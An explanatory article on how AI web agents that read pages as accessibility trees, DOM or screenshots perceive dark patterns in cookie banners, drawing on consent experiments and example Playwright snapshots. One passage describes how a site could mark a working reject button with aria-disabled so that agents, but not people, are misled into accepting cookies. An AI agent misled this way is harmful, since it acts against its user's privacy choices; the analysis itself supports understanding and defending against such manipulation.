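# Visual emphasis, dark patterns and AI agents that read web pages as text

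## What an agent receives when it reads a page without seeing it

Visual hierarchy is the ordering of a web page's elements by how strongly their size, colour, contrast and position draw the eye. Designers use it to show visitors where to look first, to warn them, and sometimes to push them towards a choice that serves the site better than it serves them. These uses depend on the visitor seeing the page, which AI agents do not always do. These agents are programs in which a language model opens websites and clicks, types and fills in forms on a person's behalf. A screenshot agent receives an image of the displayed page. A text-reading agent receives the page's code or a list of its elements in words, and in that list a bright button and a pale one can differ only in their labels. A text-reading agent may therefore miss both tricks and warnings that depend on colour.

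### Visual hierarchy and dark patterns

McGill University's guidance on page layout divides visual hierarchy into position, colour and scale. An item nearer the top left corner usually ranks higher because it comes earlier in the normal reading pattern. Bright colour, sharp contrast with the surroundings and large size make an element look more significant. In an example from the Interaction Design Foundation's *Visual Hierarchy*, viewers notice a headline in 44-point text almost at once. These effects depend on what else is on the page. A blue button on a page full of blue buttons has little salience, the degree to which an element stands out from its surroundings.

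Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things. A short, useful definition is that a dark pattern steers people towards choices they would not otherwise make. This is close to a 2020 formulation by Narayanan and colleagues, which the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (2023) reproduces alongside several others. Definitions differ on intent. Brignull's requires that the designer set out to deceive, while *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) includes any design that distorts people's choices, whatever the designer meant. The broader definition is easier to apply to a page's code, which rarely contains evidence of motive.

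*The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (Gray, Kou and colleagues, 2018) sorts 118 examples, gathered mostly from social media and designers' blogs, into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Obstruction puts an option behind extra steps, as when Stamps.com made customers telephone during business hours to close an account. Interface interference makes one option look more prominent or more available than another. The 2024 ontology, which merges ten earlier lists into 64 types of dark pattern, keeps interface interference as a broad strategy and places under it a specific form called false hierarchy, which gives one option visual precedence over another when the two should be equally prominent.

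A standard example of visual emphasis used as a dark pattern is a cookie banner with a large, bright "Accept" button and a small, grey "Decline" button. Both buttons work and the wording favours neither, so only the styling pushes users to accept.

Real examples often mix styling with words. The 2018 study describes the installer of an app called TuneUp, which offered an "express" installation, labelled as recommended, and a "custom" one, labelled as advanced. The custom option was in grey text, which made it look disabled, but it could still be clicked. Without the grey, the custom option would no longer seem disabled, but the express option would still be labelled as recommended.

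Reading a page as text removes only some kinds of interface interference, because others don't depend on the page's appearance. Gray and colleagues include preselected options, conditions hidden in small print, and questions with double negatives in the same category. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), a study of car displays, also lists preselected defaults alongside misleading button emphasis. A ticked box is still ticked in the code, and a double negative is still in the text.

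### From source code to screen

Suppose that a shop's server sends the following HTML, the markup that holds a page's words and structure:

```html
<div role="dialog" aria-label="Cookies">
  <p>We use cookies to personalise adverts.</p>
  <button class="primary">Accept</button>
  <button class="muted">Decline</button>
</div>
```

With it comes a stylesheet in CSS, the code that sets a page's colours, sizes and layout:

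```css
button   { display: block; margin-bottom: 12px; }
.primary { background: #0b57d0; color: white; width: 320px; height: 56px; }
.muted   { background: #eeeeee; color: #9a9a9a; width: 72px; height: 20px; }
```

*How Chrome Accessibility Works, Part 2*, from the open-source Chromium project that shares its code with Chrome, describes what the browser does next. The browser parses the HTML into the DOM (Document Object Model), a structured record of every element on the page, and works out which CSS rules apply to each element. It runs the page's JavaScript, which may add, change or remove elements. It calculates the layout, meaning the size and place of every box, and then draws the result. Chrome can also build an accessibility tree for assistive software such as screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. The tree is a simplified list of the page's elements with their names,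 roles (such as button, link or heading) and states.

The blue of the Accept button starts as a value in the stylesheet. The browser applies that value to the button when it resolves the styles, then draws the button as pixels. How much an agent can know about the blue depends on the stage at which its developers copy the page.

### Four copies of the same page

Raw HTML takes the least work to get, because an agent's tools can request it from the server without a browser. For the banner, the agent would receive only the HTML above. That includes every word, marks both answers as buttons, and puts Accept before Decline. The colours are in the stylesheet, which the agent doesn't receive, but the class names `primary` and `muted` are a clear hint about which answer the designer favours. Many real sites add their cookie banner with a script that only a browser would run, so the raw HTML may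 not contain the banner. Text that the stylesheet hides from human visitors also appears in the raw HTML like any other text.

An agent can instead run a real browser, wait for the scripts to finish and copy out the DOM. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sort web agents by the input they receive. They say that Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, works from this kind of structure, which can expose content that a page hides, keeps off screen or plays down for human visitors. By this stage the browser has resolved the styles, so a tool could write the exact shade of blue next to the word "Accept" if its builder chose to include it. The HTML used in the experiments in *Read More, Think More* (2026), for instance, included layout information from CSS.

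Developers cut down raw HTML before the model gets it, usually because it is too long. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) surveys the methods. Some programs strip out scripts and metadata. Others score each element against the user's instruction and the agent's past actions, and keep only the best matches. This scoring could remove a warning that has little to do with the instruction, whatever its colour.

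Accessibility trees are much shorter. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the case of a single form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML and only a few lines of tree. Playwright, a browser-automation project, supplies such trees to language models through Playwright MCP, a tool that gives an agent a browser to control. (MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside software.) In the format that Playwright's *Snapshots* documents, the banner would come out roughly like this:

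```
- dialog "Cookies" [ref=e2]:
  - paragraph [ref=e3]: We use cookies to personalise adverts.
  - button "Accept" [ref=e4]
  - button "Decline" [ref=e5]
```

A button's line gives its role, then its accessible name in quotation marks, then a reference in brackets. To decline, the model tells the tool to click `e5`. The brackets can also hold attributes. Playwright's *Snapshot testing* lists checked, disabled, expanded, invalid, level, pressed and selected, but none for colour or type size. The snapshot omits the buttons' blue and grey colours and the class names that hinted at them.

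The remaining attributes still have some use. If the Decline button did not work and the page's code marked it as disabled, its line would end in `[disabled]`. A button that only looks disabled, as TuneUp's option did, has no such mark, so on this point the snapshot is more accurate than the screen. The level attribute preserves some of the page's hierarchy. A warning coded as a top-level heading appears as `heading [level=1]`, with its text as the name, but if the developer coded it as an ordinary paragraph in huge red letters, the snapshot shows only an ordinary paragraph.

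Size and position can come back as numbers. An optional setting called `boxes` adds each element's place and dimensions in pixels:

```
  - button "Accept" [ref=e4] [box=24,560,320,56]
  - button "Decline" [ref=e5] [box=24,628,72,20]
```

A model could calculate from these figures that Accept covers about twelve times the area of Decline, which is evidence of the emphasis a person would see at a glance.

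A screenshot reverses most of these gains and losses. It keeps colour, size and position but not roles and states, so the model has to infer from appearance that a grey rectangle is a button, and whether it works. A screenshot of the visible area also leaves out anything further down the page. Kang and colleagues point out that a vision-based agent may have to scroll before it can choose a button that a text-reading agent has in its input from the start.

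The table sets the four copies side by side, taking the accessibility tree in the default form that Playwright MCP hands to a model.

| | Raw HTML, no browser | DOM with style information | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Only if the HTML itself sets it | Yes, if the tool includes it | No | Yes |
| Size | Only if the HTML itself sets it | Yes, if the tool includes it | Only with `boxes` on | Yes |
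| Position | No | Yes, if the tool includes it | Only with `boxes` on | Yes, within the view |
| Order | Order in the source | Order in the DOM | Order in the tree | As laid out on screen |
| Wording | Yes, except what scripts add | Yes | Yes, as accessible names and text | Yes, if in view and legible |
| Role | Yes, from tags and attributes | Yes, from tags and attributes | Yes | Inferred from looks |
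| Hidden elements | Present, often unmarked | Present, with the style that hides them | Usually absent | Absent |
| Disabled state | Yes, unless a script sets it | Yes | Yes, if coded as such | Inferred from looks |

The text versions of a page preserve some of the emphasis by position as order. The button that a designer puts first for human readers is usually first in the code too, so a model reads it first. However, CSS can display elements in a different order from the one in the document.

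### Layout without pixels

People often describe text-reading agents as working "without rendering", which is accurate for agents that fetch raw HTML but usually wrong, or at least imprecise, for those that use an accessibility tree. The browser has already done most of the rendering before that tree is ready.

Chromium's *Blink Accessibility* documentation says that when a page changes, Chrome's rendering engine queues the matching changes to the accessibility tree. It processes them only once the layout is "clean", meaning that no calculation of styles or positions is outstanding. This happens in parallel with the graphics processor drawing the page. Servo, a separate browser engine, similarly updates the tree during the layout pass so that the layout information is current, according to its *Generating accessibility trees for web content*. Playwright MCP opens a visible browser window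 by default, so a person at the computer can watch the blue button appear while the model receives four lines of text.

So CSS does affect what a text-reading agent receives, only selectively. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, illustrates this in W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*. A heading with the style `display:none` drops out of the tree. A heading that the stylesheet pushes thousands of units above the top of the screen stays in, although no sighted visitor can see it. The opposite mismatch exists too. University of Illinois' *Hiding Content Techniques* lists the attribute `aria-hidden="true"`, which leaves an element on the screen and removes it from the tree. (ARIA is a set of attributes with which developers describe elements to assistive software.)

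Under these rules, hiding the Decline button with `display:none` removes it for both the person and the agent. Styling it in pale grey makes it easier for the person to overlook, but the agent doesn't receive the styling. If the developer instead adds `aria-hidden="true"`, by mistake or on purpose, the person sees a normal button, but the agent receives the banner without it.

CSS can also add words. Chromium's accessibility tree includes text that a stylesheet generates before or after an element, and Chromium uses this text to help work out accessible names. Names can also come from hidden elements. In one W3C example, a hidden heading supplies the accessible name of a visible one. The label an agent reads for a button may therefore differ from the text the browser displays on it. Kang and colleagues tested a related mismatch with a quiz page whose answer buttons had HTML identifiers that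 did not match their visible text, to find out which of the two an agent uses.

Some visual information is lost after the browser has built its accessibility tree. According to Chromium, each node in its tree has a role and a bounding box, and can carry any of more than 100 other attributes, though most nodes use five to ten. *The Browser Accessibility Tree*, a guide from the accessibility consultancy TPGi, notes that a change of style may reach assistive software "by other means" even when the styled words get no node of their own. Browsers can therefore expose styling to such software, but the people who designed the snapshots that agents commonly receive chose to leave it out.

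BrowserGym, a toolkit for research on web agents, trims the tree from Chrome further. According to *Region4Web* (2026), it discards nodes with no accessible content and removes generic containers that have no properties of their own. Those containers often group related items, so removing them can collapse a set of options and the note that applies to them into one flat list. Grouping is also a visual cue, and a reader of the flat list has to reconstruct it from the wording. *Region4Web* instead keeps a container when at least two of its branches have something visible in them.

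### Which agents get text, images or both

As of June 2026, Kang and colleagues classify agents that mix inputs by their main one. They class the computer-use agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as vision-based. These agents receive screenshots and respond with mouse and keyboard actions. Skyvern, an open-source framework, also works mainly from images. Browser Use is DOM-based. AutoGen's WebSurfer relies on the accessibility tree and a set of marks, which are labels that tie each element to something the model can act on.

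In that study, AutoGen, Skyvern and Browser Use all ran on the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini, but each took in pages differently. So what an agent could know about a button's colour depended on the software around the model.

Designs that combine text and screenshots are common, partly because accessibility trees can be incomplete. Many live sites do not fully meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the standard for making pages usable with assistive software, and *Building Browser Agents* attributes this to a lack of effort by developers. A button can therefore appear in a snapshot without a name, leaving the model with no information about what it does. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave their agent the accessibility tree along with a screenshot in which every usable element was marked with an identifier. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) lists such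 marked screenshots as a separate form of input, alongside HTML, accessibility trees and plain screenshots. OpenAI advises websites to label their elements for its browser, which suggests that its agents do not rely on images alone.

Playwright MCP's screenshot function is always available, so an agent that normally reads text can ask for a picture if its model accepts images. An optional vision mode, described in Playwright's *Vision Mode*, also lets the agent click at a given point on the screen. The documentation recommends this mode for maps, charts, drawing programs and icons without accessible names, and text snapshots wherever the accessibility tree is enough for the task.

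That advice makes sense for cost and reliability, but an agent that follows it can miss visual emphasis. The snapshot of the cookie banner includes both buttons, named and working, so an agent that takes a screenshot only when the text is inadequate would have no reason to take one and would not learn that one button was blue.

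## A cookie banner with a bright accept button and greyed-out alternatives

An agent that misses a button's colour benefits only as much as that colour influences people. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) measured this influence in a field experiment that showed six versions of a cookie consent banner to 563 people in the United States, including one with a bright accept button above two grey alternatives. Greying the alternatives had little effect on what people chose, but removing the reject button had a large effect.

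### How the experiment worked

Farronato and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit adults who mainly used the Chrome browser. Of the 1,227 people who started, 877 were eligible and agreed to take part, and 563 produced usable data. Participants installed Cookie Manager, a browser extension that displayed the researchers' banner on the sites they visited, including sites that didn't ask for consent. If a site had its own banner, the extension replaced it.

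The participants first visited 20 assigned sites in random order, ranging from Facebook and Amazon to little-known ones such as MerrySky. They then browsed as usual for a week. During that week, banners could appear at most once every 10 minutes for some participants and once every 60 minutes for others, but this difference had no detectable effect on their choices. Whenever someone reached a site for the first time and a banner was due, the extension picked one of the six designs at random. Each participant therefore saw several designs, which let the researchers compare the same person's choices across designs.

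When a participant clicked an option, Cookie Manager made the same choice on the site's own consent form where it could. It searched the form for HTML, CSS and wording typical of accept and reject buttons, then selected the matching one. So a program that worked from page code was already answering cookie banners for people, although it followed fixed rules and had no language model.

Every banner also had an X in the corner. Clicking it left the site's default in place, which on American sites normally means accepting all cookies.

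The baseline banner listed settings, accept and reject, in that order, with no option emphasised. Participants who saw it accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% during the week of ordinary browsing. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the assigned sites first, then the figure for ordinary browsing. The baseline row gives percentages, and the other rows give differences from it in percentage points. A dagger marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

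| Banner | Buttons, top to bottom | Accept all | Reject all | Close with the X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Settings, accept, reject | 65% / 61% | 24% / 14% | 8% / 22% |
| Accept-first | Accept, reject, settings | +2.0† / +3.8 | −0.7† / −0.1† | −1.0† / −4.1 |
| Greyed | Accept, grey reject, grey settings | +3.5 / +3.1 | −1.7† / −1.6† | −1.2† / −2.0 |
| Reject-first | Reject, accept, settings | +0.3† / +0.4† | +1.4† / +2.0 | −1.2 / −2.3 |
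| Hidden-reject | Accept, settings | +8.3 / +5.4 | −17.8 / −9.4 | +3.9 / +1.9† |
| Hidden-accept | Reject, settings | −46.4 / −42.7 | +19.3 / +8.6 | +23.3 / +30.2 |

### What the grey added

The greyed banner raised acceptance over the baseline by 3.5 points on the assigned sites and 3.1 points in ordinary browsing. But besides greying the alternatives, it moves the accept button from second place to first. The accept-first banner makes the same move without any grey, so subtracting its effect leaves the effect of the colour. That effect is 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 points on the assigned sites and 3.1 − 3.8 = −0.7 points in ordinary browsing, where people accepted slightly less often when the alternatives were grey. Farronato and colleagues report the same two figures in an appendix, and neither is statistically significant.

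An experiment can also miss a real effect because it has too little data. The standard error of each figure is about 1 point, so the true effect on the assigned sites could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.5 and 3.5 points. An analysis in the appendix narrows the range by pooling all 23,685 choices from both phases. Acceptance was 0.2 points higher under the greyed banner than under the accept-first banner, with a standard error of 0.8. That result is hard to reconcile with an average effect of much more than 2 points in either direction.

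Greying the alternatives may have affected people who did not click "accept". In ordinary browsing, it raised the share of people who closed the banner by 2.1 percentage points, which is statistically significant, and lowered rejections by 1.4 points, which is just short of significant. If the drop in rejections is real, it is about a tenth of the baseline, where 14% of choices were rejections. Closing the banner on a typical American site counts as accepting its cookies, so the grey could have led some people to accept cookies they would have preferred to reject, without increasing the number who clicked "accept".

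There are also reasons to expect a small effect in this study. Participants saw about 40 of the researchers' banners on average, so they had plenty of chances to learn that the grey buttons worked, though a pilot found no sign that meeting one design changed people's responses to later ones. The study also tested only one style of greying. The results provide little evidence of how people would respond to a much smaller and fainter decline button, as in the earlier example where Accept had twelve times the area of Decline. However, Farronato and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2019 and 2024, that also found minimal effects from highlighting one option.

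The later, January version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion, describing greying as having "null-to-small impacts" and finding that obstruction matters far more. In slides from February, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) rank differences in colour slightly above changes of order. That ranking fits the results on the assigned sites, where the greyed banner did better than the accept-first one, but it reverses in ordinary browsing. The greyed banner also includes the change of order, so its total effect can't show that colour matters more.

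The paper also contains an economic model of how people choose, but the model can't measure the effect of greying the reject button. It gives each option a value, θ, and greying an option changes that value to θ + δθ², where δ is a negative number that the researchers estimate from the data. They set the value of rejecting at zero, as a reference point for the other options, so greying the reject button changes its value by δ × 0², which is zero whatever δ is. The model can only measure the effect of grey on the settings button, and those estimates are very imprecise. For the largest group of users, δ is −1.61 with a standard error of 10.2.

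### Three banners and two trees

Suppose that a developer builds the baseline, accept-first and greyed banners from the same parts, changing only the order of the buttons in the code and the CSS. In the snapshot format that Playwright gives to language models, and leaving out the explanatory text, the baseline would come out roughly like this:

```
- dialog "Cookie consent" [ref=e2]:
  - button "Close" [ref=e3]
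  - button "Cookie Settings" [ref=e4]
  - button "Accept All Cookies" [ref=e5]
  - button "Reject All Cookies" [ref=e6]
```

The accept-first banner would produce this tree:

```
- dialog "Cookie consent" [ref=e2]:
  - button "Close" [ref=e3]
  - button "Accept All Cookies" [ref=e4]
  - button "Reject All Cookies" [ref=e5]
  - button "Cookie Settings" [ref=e6]
```

And the greyed banner would produce this one:

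```
- dialog "Cookie consent" [ref=e2]:
  - button "Close" [ref=e3]
  - button "Accept All Cookies" [ref=e4]
  - button "Reject All Cookies" [ref=e5]
  - button "Cookie Settings" [ref=e6]
```

The accept-first and greyed trees are identical. They would stay identical with the `boxes` setting turned on if the grey buttons were as large as the others.

A developer could check this automatically with Playwright, which has a testing function that compares a live page with a saved tree, including the order of elements. A test that used the accept-first tree as its template would pass on the greyed banner but fail on the baseline banner, where the settings button comes first.

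The grey has no effect on an agent that receives only this tree. The model gets the same text for both banners, so its probability of clicking any given button is the same for both, and any difference between two runs would come from randomness in the model's output. This result is more certain than the human experiment can provide, but it does not apply to agents that also receive CSS or a screenshot.

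The text preserves the change of order. A model that reads the accept-first tree reads "Accept All Cookies" before the other two options, as a person reading down the banner does. Among people, that change raised acceptance by 3.8 points in ordinary browsing, more than the grey added in either phase. All the participants were human, so the results don't show whether order affects language models in the same way.

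A developer could also move the accept button to the top with the CSS property `order`, which changes the order on screen but not in the DOM. The agent would then receive the baseline tree for all three banners. *order CSS property*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, warns that this gives people different experiences depending on how they access the page. A page on the CSS Working Group's wiki records a proposal to let developers mark a sequence as meaningful, so that browsers would update the accessibility information to match the displayed order and an agent reading the tree would receive that order too.

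These trees represent a banner in which every option is a button. If the decline option were a text link, the agent would receive a different role for it.

### When the grey button is also disabled

The grey buttons in the experiment worked normally, like TuneUp's grey option, so their lines in the tree carry no mark. If a developer also disabled the reject button in the HTML, its line would change:

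```
  - button "Reject All Cookies" [disabled] [ref=e5]
```

The greyed tree now differs from the accept-first tree by one word, which is accurate. According to CodeShack's *The HTML aria-disabled attribute*, HTML's `disabled` attribute makes a button unusable and dims it. Neither the person nor the agent can use the option, and both have some indication of that.

Accessibility code makes this less reliable. Developers can also write `aria-disabled="true"`, which describes a button as disabled without disabling it. MDN's *aria-disabled* notes that the developer must add JavaScript to stop the button from working and change its appearance separately. According to CodeShack, the button still responds to clicks and submits its form until a script stops it.

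The snapshot doesn't distinguish between the two methods. W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings 1.0* (2021) tells browsers to report HTML features to assistive software in the same way as the equivalent ARIA attributes, unless it specifies otherwise. Playwright likewise takes the states in its snapshots from either source. The possible combinations look like this:

| Code for the reject button | Appearance | State in the snapshot | Works when clicked |
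|---|---|---|---|
| Grey set in CSS only | Grey | None | Yes |
| HTML `disabled` | Dimmed | `[disabled]` | No |
| `aria-disabled="true"` and nothing else | Normal | `[disabled]` | Yes |
| `aria-disabled="true"`, grey CSS and a script that blocks clicks | Grey | `[disabled]` | No |

A reject button marked only with `aria-disabled="true"` can mislead the agent instead of the person. The person sees an ordinary button and can click it to reject cookies, while the agent reads that the button is disabled and may not try it. A developer may have forgotten to remove the attribute, or the site's owner may have wanted agents to accept cookies without human visitors noticing anything unusual.

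Blind users could run into the same problem. In the compatibility tests in *aria-disabled attribute (aria)*, all eleven combinations of screen reader and browser convey the disabled state on a button. Some screen readers announce it as "dimmed", so a listener could hear that word for a button that is bright blue on the screen.

### When the reject button is missing

The hidden-reject banner takes away the option itself, at least on the first screen. Its tree would be:

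```
- dialog "Cookie consent" [ref=e2]:
  - button "Close" [ref=e3]
  - button "Accept All Cookies" [ref=e4]
  - button "Cookie Settings" [ref=e5]
```

Among people, this design cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites, about three quarters of the baseline rate, and by 9.4 points in ordinary browsing, about two thirds. Of the 17.8 points, 8.3 shifted to accepting all cookies, 5.6 to accepting some categories and 3.9 to closing the banner. The design also puts the accept button first, but that explains very little of the drop. Farronato and colleagues separated the two changes and found that hiding the reject button accounted for 17.1 points on the assigned sites and 9.3 in ordinary browsing.

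A text-reading agent has no advantage when the reject button is missing from the page, because the button is missing from the tree as well. The agent is unaffected by greying, but greying had only a small average effect on people in this experiment. An agent that searches the page instead of reading all of it has the same problem with a missing button. Playwright's `browser_find` tool returns the parts of a snapshot that contain a given word. A search for "reject" finds the right button in the baseline, accept-first and greyed trees, whatever its position in the list, but finds nothing in the hidden-reject tree.

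To reject cookies, the agent has to infer that "Cookie Settings" leads to a way of doing so, click it and read a second snapshot. The experiment's settings screen listed six categories of cookie, with none selected. For participants who came from the hidden-reject banner, it also left out the "Reject All Cookies" button that it offered under some other designs. With a made-up label for the final button, part of the tree might look like this:

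```
  - checkbox "Preferences and functionality" [ref=e7]
  - checkbox "Performance and analytics" [ref=e8]
  - checkbox "Ad selection, delivery, and reporting" [ref=e9]
  - button "Save choices" [ref=e10]
```

None of the boxes is marked `[checked]`, so the agent can work out that saving the form as it stands rejects all non-essential cookies. But the word "reject" doesn't appear, and an agent that expects a button with that label could reasonably conclude that the site doesn't offer one.

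Participants who went through the settings screen spent about four seconds longer on the banner, and most of those who would otherwise have rejected cookies did not go that far. For an agent, the extra step means another click and another snapshot. If its user has told it to reject cookies everywhere, it may be more persistent than a person. If the user has only asked it to buy a pair of shoes, it may click whichever button removes the banner soonest.

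The close button poses another problem unrelated to colour. In the tree it is `button "Close"`, which doesn't indicate what closing does to the cookies. In a survey at the end of the study, 52.2% of participants thought closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, and only 21.7% thought it meant accepting them. Apart from the effect of changing the button order, hiding the reject button made people in ordinary browsing 6.0 percentage points more likely to close the banner, but had no significant effect on how often they clicked "accept". Some of those who closed it probably thought they had refused cookies. An agent that treats "Close" as a neutral or privacy-friendly choice would make the same mistake, unless the banner's text explains the default.

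The experiment also did not test persuasive wording, such as a label that makes refusal sound foolish. The researchers left it out because wording can vary in so many ways that they would have needed far more participants. This omission is significant for text-reading agents, because they receive such wording in full.

People strongly dislike obstruction when they can compare it with the alternative. In autumn 2025 the researchers surveyed 320 of their earlier participants, plus another 471 people in the United States and 471 in the European Union. Lin reports that 95.3% preferred a banner with accept, reject and settings buttons to one without the reject button. The survey did not compare either banner with one whose alternatives were greyed out.

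Lin estimates that a banner with no manipulation and a default of accepting cookies would be worth about $0.60 per user per week compared with current American practice. A single privacy choice in the browser, applied to every site, would be worth about $4.60. Most of the additional gain is time saved on banners, so someone whose agent already deals with them would gain less. With the browser setting, though, the agent would not need to find a reject button that the site had hidden.

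## A decline option shown as a text link

Farronato and colleagues tested banners that offered every choice as a button, and greying some buttons had little effect. Other sites use a button for accepting but a text link for declining, often inside the explanatory paragraph. Berens, Dietmann and colleagues found in *Cookie Disclaimers* (2022) that about 90% of people accepted all cookies when the decline option was a link, compared with 57% when it was a button that matched the accept button. An accessibility tree omits the link's faint appearance but keeps the link, its words and its place in the paragraph. A text-reading agent should therefore be less likely than a person to overlook it, though it may still click "accept".

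### How people responded to the link

Berens and colleagues recruited 521 people through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and told them the study was about website design. The experiment actually tested how they responded to a cookie banner that appeared as they opened the questionnaire. Each person saw one of 40 versions of the banner, which combined five presentations of the decline option, four labels for it and two explanatory texts. Accepting and declining each took one click in every version.

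| Decline option | People | Accepted all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Button that matches the accept button | 95 | 57% |
| Button, with the highlight on accept | 103 | About 64% |
| Button, with the highlight on decline | 109 | 43% |
| Text link in the explanation | 214 | About 90% |

The 64% is calculated from the other three rates and the total of 360 acceptances. The last row combines two versions, with the link in the middle or at the end of the explanation, because their results were almost the same.

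Berens and colleagues say people were 5 to 12 times less likely to accept when the decline option was a button rather than a link. Those figures are ratios of odds, which exaggerate the difference if read as ratios of probabilities. The odds of accepting are the number of people who accept divided by the number who don't. They were 57/43, or about 1.3, with matching buttons and about 90/10, or 9, with a link. The odds were therefore nearly 7 times as high with a link, but the share of people who accepted was only about 1.6 times as high. The 5 and the 12 come from comparing the link with the other two button designs. A gap of 33 percentage points is still very large for a change that added no clicks.

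One likely reason is that few people read the explanatory paragraph that contained the link. Only 34% of all participants reported reading it, while 73% reported reading the button labels. When Berens and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice, 14 said they had seen only one option, and 13 of those had been shown a link. Another 26 said they had accepted by accident, and 19 of those had been shown a link.

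Together, these two kinds of mistake account for at most 32 of the 214 people who were shown a link (15%), which is less than half of the gap. The true share may be higher, since nobody asked participants directly whether they had noticed the link. Convenience also seems to have mattered. Of the people shown a link, 62 (about 29%) accepted because it was quick or easy, compared with 12% of those shown matching buttons. Some participants assumed rejecting cookies would take several clicks, although here it took one.

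Field experiments have found smaller effects in the same direction. *Digital Nudging and Cookie Rejection* (Congiu, Moscati and Scacchi, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment by Bauer and colleagues on company websites. Replacing two matching buttons with a large green accept button and a decline link raised acceptance from about 20% to 37%. Because size, colour and the link changed together, the experiment can't isolate the link's effect.

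Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested the reverse on a German shopping site by showing some visitors "accept" as a text link. The banner had no decline option, but visitors could ignore it. On mobile devices, 39.2% of visitors shown the link clicked it, compared with 50.8% of those shown a highlighted accept button. On desktop computers, the figures were 21.1% and 26.9%. People seem to use an option less when it is a link, whether it accepts or declines, although the link and button in this comparison also differed in colour.

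### Highlighting and wording

Before the main experiment, Berens and colleagues tested their highlighting by showing 71 people three banners, each with one blue button and one white button. Between 80% and 96% picked the blue one as more prominent. In the main experiment, the odds of accepting were 2.43 times as high with the highlight on "accept" as with the highlight on "decline". Neither version differed significantly from a banner with matching buttons. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result is consistent with the small effect of greying.

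The wording of the decline option also mattered. Berens and colleagues tested "Reject", "No additional cookies", "Only necessary cookies" and "Save choice", and they contradict themselves about one comparison. They write in their results section that changing "No additional cookies" to "Only necessary cookies" made people more than twice as likely to accept, but in their discussion that "Only necessary cookies" made people more likely to decline.

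The appendix shows that the discussion is right. The odds of accepting under "No additional cookies" were 2.25 times the odds under "Only necessary cookies", so "Only necessary cookies" reduced acceptance. The other comparisons confirm this. The odds under "Only necessary cookies" were 0.404 times those under "Reject", and multiplying the two ratios gives 0.909, the ratio the appendix gives for "No additional cookies" against "Reject". "Save choice" also had lower acceptance than "Reject", but the difference was just short of significant.

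Berens and colleagues suggest that "Reject" worried people who thought the website might not work without cookies, a fear 49 participants mentioned. "Only necessary cookies" implies that the site will still have what it needs. The explanatory text had no detectable effect, even when it recommended accepting, probably because most people skipped it.

Congiu and colleagues tested colour and wording together on 358 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid tasks. One button was black and the other light grey. The ordinary labels were "Accept all cookies" and "Reject non-necessary". The negated labels were "Don't reject non-necessary", which means accept, and "Don't accept non-necessary", which means reject. The table gives the share of people who rejected non-necessary cookies.

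| Labels | Accept button black | Reject button black |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 34% |
| Negated | 45% | 80% |

Moving the black colour to the reject button raised rejection by 7 points under the ordinary labels, which is not statistically significant. Negating the labels raised it by 18 points, and making both changes raised it by 53. The colour change therefore added 35 points when the labels were confusing, compared with 7 when they were ordinary.

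Congiu and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't work out what the buttons meant chose the more prominent one. If so, the 80% overstates how many people wanted to reject cookies, because some chose by colour. The median decision took about 13 seconds with negated labels and a black accept button, compared with 6 seconds with ordinary labels, so people did find the negated labels harder.

Utz and colleagues conclude that nudging has a large effect, but most of it came from boxes that were already ticked. With every box ticked in advance, about 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes were empty. On banners with an accept and a decline button, highlighting "accept" raised acceptance on mobile from 41% to 45.6% and made almost no difference on desktop. A text version of the page preserves the ticked boxes, which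 had the stronger effect, but not the highlighting.

### The link in the accessibility tree

Suppose that a banner has two matching buttons. With made-up explanatory text, its tree would look roughly like this:

```
- dialog "Cookies" [ref=e2]:
  - paragraph [ref=e3]: We would like to use marketing cookies. You can change your choice later.
  - button "Accept" [ref=e4]
  - button "Reject" [ref=e5]
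```

If the developer moves the decline option into the middle of the paragraph as a link, the tree becomes the following, leaving out the link's address:

```
- dialog "Cookies" [ref=e2]:
  - paragraph [ref=e3]:
    - text: We would like to use marketing cookies.
    - link "Reject" [ref=e4]
    - text: You can change your choice later.
  - button "Accept" [ref=e5]
```

As with the grey buttons, the tree omits the styling that makes one option a large, bright button and the other a few small words. It marks the first as `button` and the second as `link`.

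Even that contrast depends on how the developer wrote the page. CSS can make a link look like a large button, or an HTML button look like a text link. In the second case, the tree lists two buttons where a person sees only one. Ordinary text with a script that responds to clicks is the least helpful to an agent. If the developer gives it no role, the tree may show "Reject" as part of the paragraph, with no sign that it can be clicked.

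An agent can sometimes work around this. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) describes one that reads accessibility trees and looks for options such as "Reject All" and "Deny All". When a pop-up has the word "close" as plain text near an unlabelled clickable element, the agent uses the text to work out which element to click.

The link stays inside the paragraph in the second tree, but its position may have the opposite effect on an agent. A person who skips the paragraph goes straight to the accept button, while a model that receives the second tree reads "Reject" before "Accept" because the paragraph comes first. In the first tree, "Accept" comes before "Reject".

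The tree keeps the link's full label, but the label may not explain much by itself. In the experiment by Bauer and colleagues, the decline link was part of the sentence "You can reject cookies by clicking here". If only the last word of such a sentence is a link, the tree contains `link "here"`. A model that reads the whole sentence can easily tell what the link does, but some agent software reduces a page to its clickable elements. The model would then receive a link called "here" next to a button called "Accept".

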